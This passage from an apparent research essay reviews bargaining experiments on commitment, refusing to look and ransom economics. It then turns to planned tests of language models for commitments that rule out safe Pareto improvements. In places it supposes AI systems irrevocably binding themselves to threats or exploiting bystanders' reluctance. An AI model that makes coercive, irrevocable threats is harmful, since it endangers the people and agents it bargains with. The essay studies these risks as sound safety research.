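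No responder committed to €10. Their average commitment in the two groups was about €6.45, and the most common choice was an even split. When both players could commit, responders made fewer ambitious commitments than when only they could. Proposers committed as well, mostly to an even split. In the later rounds, both groups earned almost 100 percent of the available money, while the ordinary Ultimatum Game still produced substantial losses. Incompatible commitments must therefore have been very rare by then.

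This is good evidence for Kokotajlo's view. The players could bind themselves completely and had to do so blindly, yet they mostly avoided ruin by asking for a fair share, even though there were two plausible ideas of what was fair. Splitting the whole sum equally gives each player €6, while splitting the gain from agreeing equally gives the proposer €7 and the responder €5. Most chose €6 each.

But the situation was about as easy as a commitment race could be. Everyone knew the rules and the amount, each commitment was a single number, and participants whose commitments clashed lost only the deal. They also came from one student population and had time to learn what others would do. AI systems from different developers might not have the same shared sense of which split is obvious.

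Other experiments suggest that people don't fully use their power to commit. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a study by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders chose both a minimum offer and how much backing down would cost them. Many chose a cost too low to make their commitment credible, and proposers gave them less than they gave responders whose commitments were credible. An agent that always bound itself completely couldn't back down this way.

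The same study varied whether responders learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own, and found that this made no difference to what they committed to. If people don't react to an opponent's earlier commitment, the opponent has little reason to hurry. But the responders may have failed to see the importance of the proposer's commitment, and a more capable agent would probably not make that mistake.

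Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008) ran bargaining experiments that included some obstinate players who never changed their demands. Other participants began to imitate these players, hoping to pass for them, and some gave in to obstinate demands at once. The imitators resemble Kokotajlo's bullies and those who gave in resemble his cowards, although the results differed from the theory in several quantitative respects. So a few stubborn agents may be enough to make others act stubbornly, even people who would otherwise divide things evenly.

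### Choosing not to look

In a commitment race, agents also choose how much to learn about each other. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) studied a simple version of this choice with 254 participants in Copenhagen. Pairs played the demand game for 100 points, worth about $3.60, but one player claimed first and the other could look at that claim before making her own.

In one version, the second player had to decide in advance whether to look at the first player's claim, and the first player learned her decision. Refusing to look works like the blindfold in Chicken, and leaves the first player with no reason to make a large claim. In another version, she made this decision in secret.

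| Second player | First player's average claim | Second player's average claim | Points earned by both, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always looks, by the rules | 60.2 | 43.4 | 83.5 |
| Chooses openly to look | 63.3 | 42.8 | 77.1 |
| Openly refuses to look | 49.6 | 50.2 | 92.4 |
| Chooses secretly to look | 59.9 | 43.6 | 80.3 |
| Secretly refuses to look | 59.9 | 49.0 | 45.2 |

The second player did better by openly refusing to look, earning about 46 points compared with about 31 when she openly chose to look. When she openly refused, nearly 90 percent of the claims on each side were for exactly half, and the claims clashed in only 7 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent when she openly looked. But when the first player couldn't see that she had refused, the two lost more than half of the points. This is a small example of DiGiovanni's problem, that a firm policy does no good if the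 other side has to choose without knowing about it.

People learned this slowly. In the first of 15 rounds, more than 60 percent of second players openly chose to look, and by the end fewer than 15 percent did. Poulsen suggests that they started out believing that information is always good, which is sensible in most of life, and had to unlearn it. This result supports Dai's point about unfamiliar threats. People can learn the right response through repeated small losses, but an agent that binds itself permanently may get only one attempt.

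Second players in the experiment who had seen a large claim sometimes refused it by asking for more than was left, so that both players got nothing. When second players had openly chosen to look, they refused often enough that claims of 50, 60 or 75 earned the first player not much less than the best claim, 65. The refusal rule would also make greedy and fair claims almost equally profitable, but fair claims would earn slightly more, whereas in the experiment greed still had a slight advantage.

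None of these experiments directly stages a commitment race, in which both sides would choose when to stop thinking and bind themselves. Poulsen's comes closest because one player decides whether to learn about the other, but the other player has no such choice, and neither can gain time by committing sooner.

### Threats in unfamiliar forms

Poulsen describes two further experiments which show that the form of a demand can matter a lot. In one, by Poulsen and Tan (2006), the responder in an Ultimatum Game committed to a minimum offer, and the proposer could choose whether to see it. Many proposers chose not to look and offered half. Many of those who looked refused to hand over most of the money, even when they knew the responder had committed to accepting nothing less. They gave up a small but certain gain rather than yield to an opponent who had already committed. Samin recommends doing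 this, but a narrow consequentialist never would.

In an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), players could bargain through a delegate whose pay depended on the result. A responder, who accepts or rejects the offered split, could commit herself to rejecting small offers by paying her delegate only for bringing back a large share. Responders got 48.8 percent of the money with delegates, compared with 39.2 percent without them. None of them demanded nearly everything, although the theory predicted that they would.

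Delegates also helped proposers. If the responder rejected an offer, the proposer's delegate went unpaid too, and responders seem to have been more reluctant to refuse when a third person would suffer. Proposers took advantage of this by having their delegates make lower offers. A threatener who can put bystanders at risk could exploit the same reluctance on a far larger scale. An AI system that had learned from people to spare bystanders might share that reluctance, unless it had bound itself to refuse regardless.

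### What kidnapping can show

Ransoms are closer to the threats that worry Kokotajlo, because the victim stands to lose something precious. He and Dai both used such cases in their exchange, but neither gave figures on how often people pay or whether paying leads to more kidnapping. Kidnapping is rare in most countries, but that doesn't resolve either question.

Suppose a kidnapping costs the kidnapper $10,000 to carry out and brings a ransom of $100,000 if the family pays. Without police, kidnapping would be unprofitable only if families paid less than one time in ten. Now suppose that going to prison would be as bad for the kidnapper as losing $300,000. A chance of prison slightly above 30 percent is then enough to deter him, even if every family pays and he keeps the money. Kidnapping can therefore be rare even where families always pay.

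This supports Kokotajlo's view that a society can work even if its members handle threats badly, but not his view that individuals have good defences. It also offers no reassurance about AI systems that meet before anyone can police them. The race is dangerous because such systems might bind themselves to threats before they create the equivalent of a police force.

Comparing places that pay kidnappers with places that don't is not enough to show whether concessions encourage kidnapping, because families and governments have more occasions to pay where kidnappers are more active. Payments and kidnappings would rise together even if paying had no effect. A better test would compare the number of kidnappings before and after a government changed its policy. Even a clear result would apply only to kidnappers who can observe that policy and adapt, not to opponents who have irrevocably committed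 beforehand.

### Testing the AI systems themselves

The more closely AI systems resemble people, the more the experiments on people reveal about them. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to study current models directly, looking for reasoning that would rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to bargaining that leave every side at least as well off. Its April 2026 agenda proposes starting with ordinary conversations and moving on to negotiations between language models that delegate to other agents.

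The tests would check whether a model recommends a commitment incompatible with SPIs, perhaps at the user's request, or fails to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help. They would also check whether it misunderstands what an SPI is, rejects one because of a muddled argument about the other side's incentives, or expresses certainty about questions that experts still dispute.

The test most relevant to commitment races gives a model a high-stakes decision, with enough time and tools to investigate, and checks whether it commits without investigating. A model that fails is hasty even when it has no reason to hurry. But passing wouldn't show that the model is safe in a race, where an agent may have a good selfish reason to stop thinking early.

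DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes how he would begin this work and which failures he would count as unambiguous. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says the Center has also posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. The update gives no scores, doesn't name the models, and says very limited staff capacity is holding back progress.

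In the agenda, the Center's researchers judge informally that current models are "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though the models help with some conceptual tasks. This supports Dai's view only slightly, because someone can be bad at the theory of bargaining and still refuse unfair demands, as most participants in the Ultimatum Game presumably did. The judgement is also about models available in early 2026, and the Center expects the range of tasks models can handle to grow, perhaps quickly.

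One commenter asked how testing current systems could reveal anything about the way far more powerful ones would bargain. DiGiovanni replied that AI safety researchers commonly study current systems to prepare for dangerous ones, and that he saw no reason the method would suit this problem less. The agenda is more cautious and says that it is unclear how well the evidence will transfer, and that unambiguous failures are likely in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

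The agenda also gives a reason to take Dai's worry about inherited habits seriously. It treats attitudes about decision theory as not self-correcting. A system that forecasts the weather badly will discover its errors when it compares its forecasts with the weather, but one that thinks it rational to give in to threats can attribute every loss to bad luck in which opponents it faced. Later systems might therefore keep attitudes they got from earlier systems or from people, even if they are much more capable in other ways.

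Tests that only ask a model what it would do also don't involve binding commitments, since a model that says in a conversation that it will never accept less than half can still accept less. Researchers could come closer to Kokotajlo's case by having each model write a program to bargain in its place, and by letting the models decide how long to study each other before submitting their programs. They could also raise the stakes while keeping the offered share the same, to see whether the models' refusals disappear as people's do.
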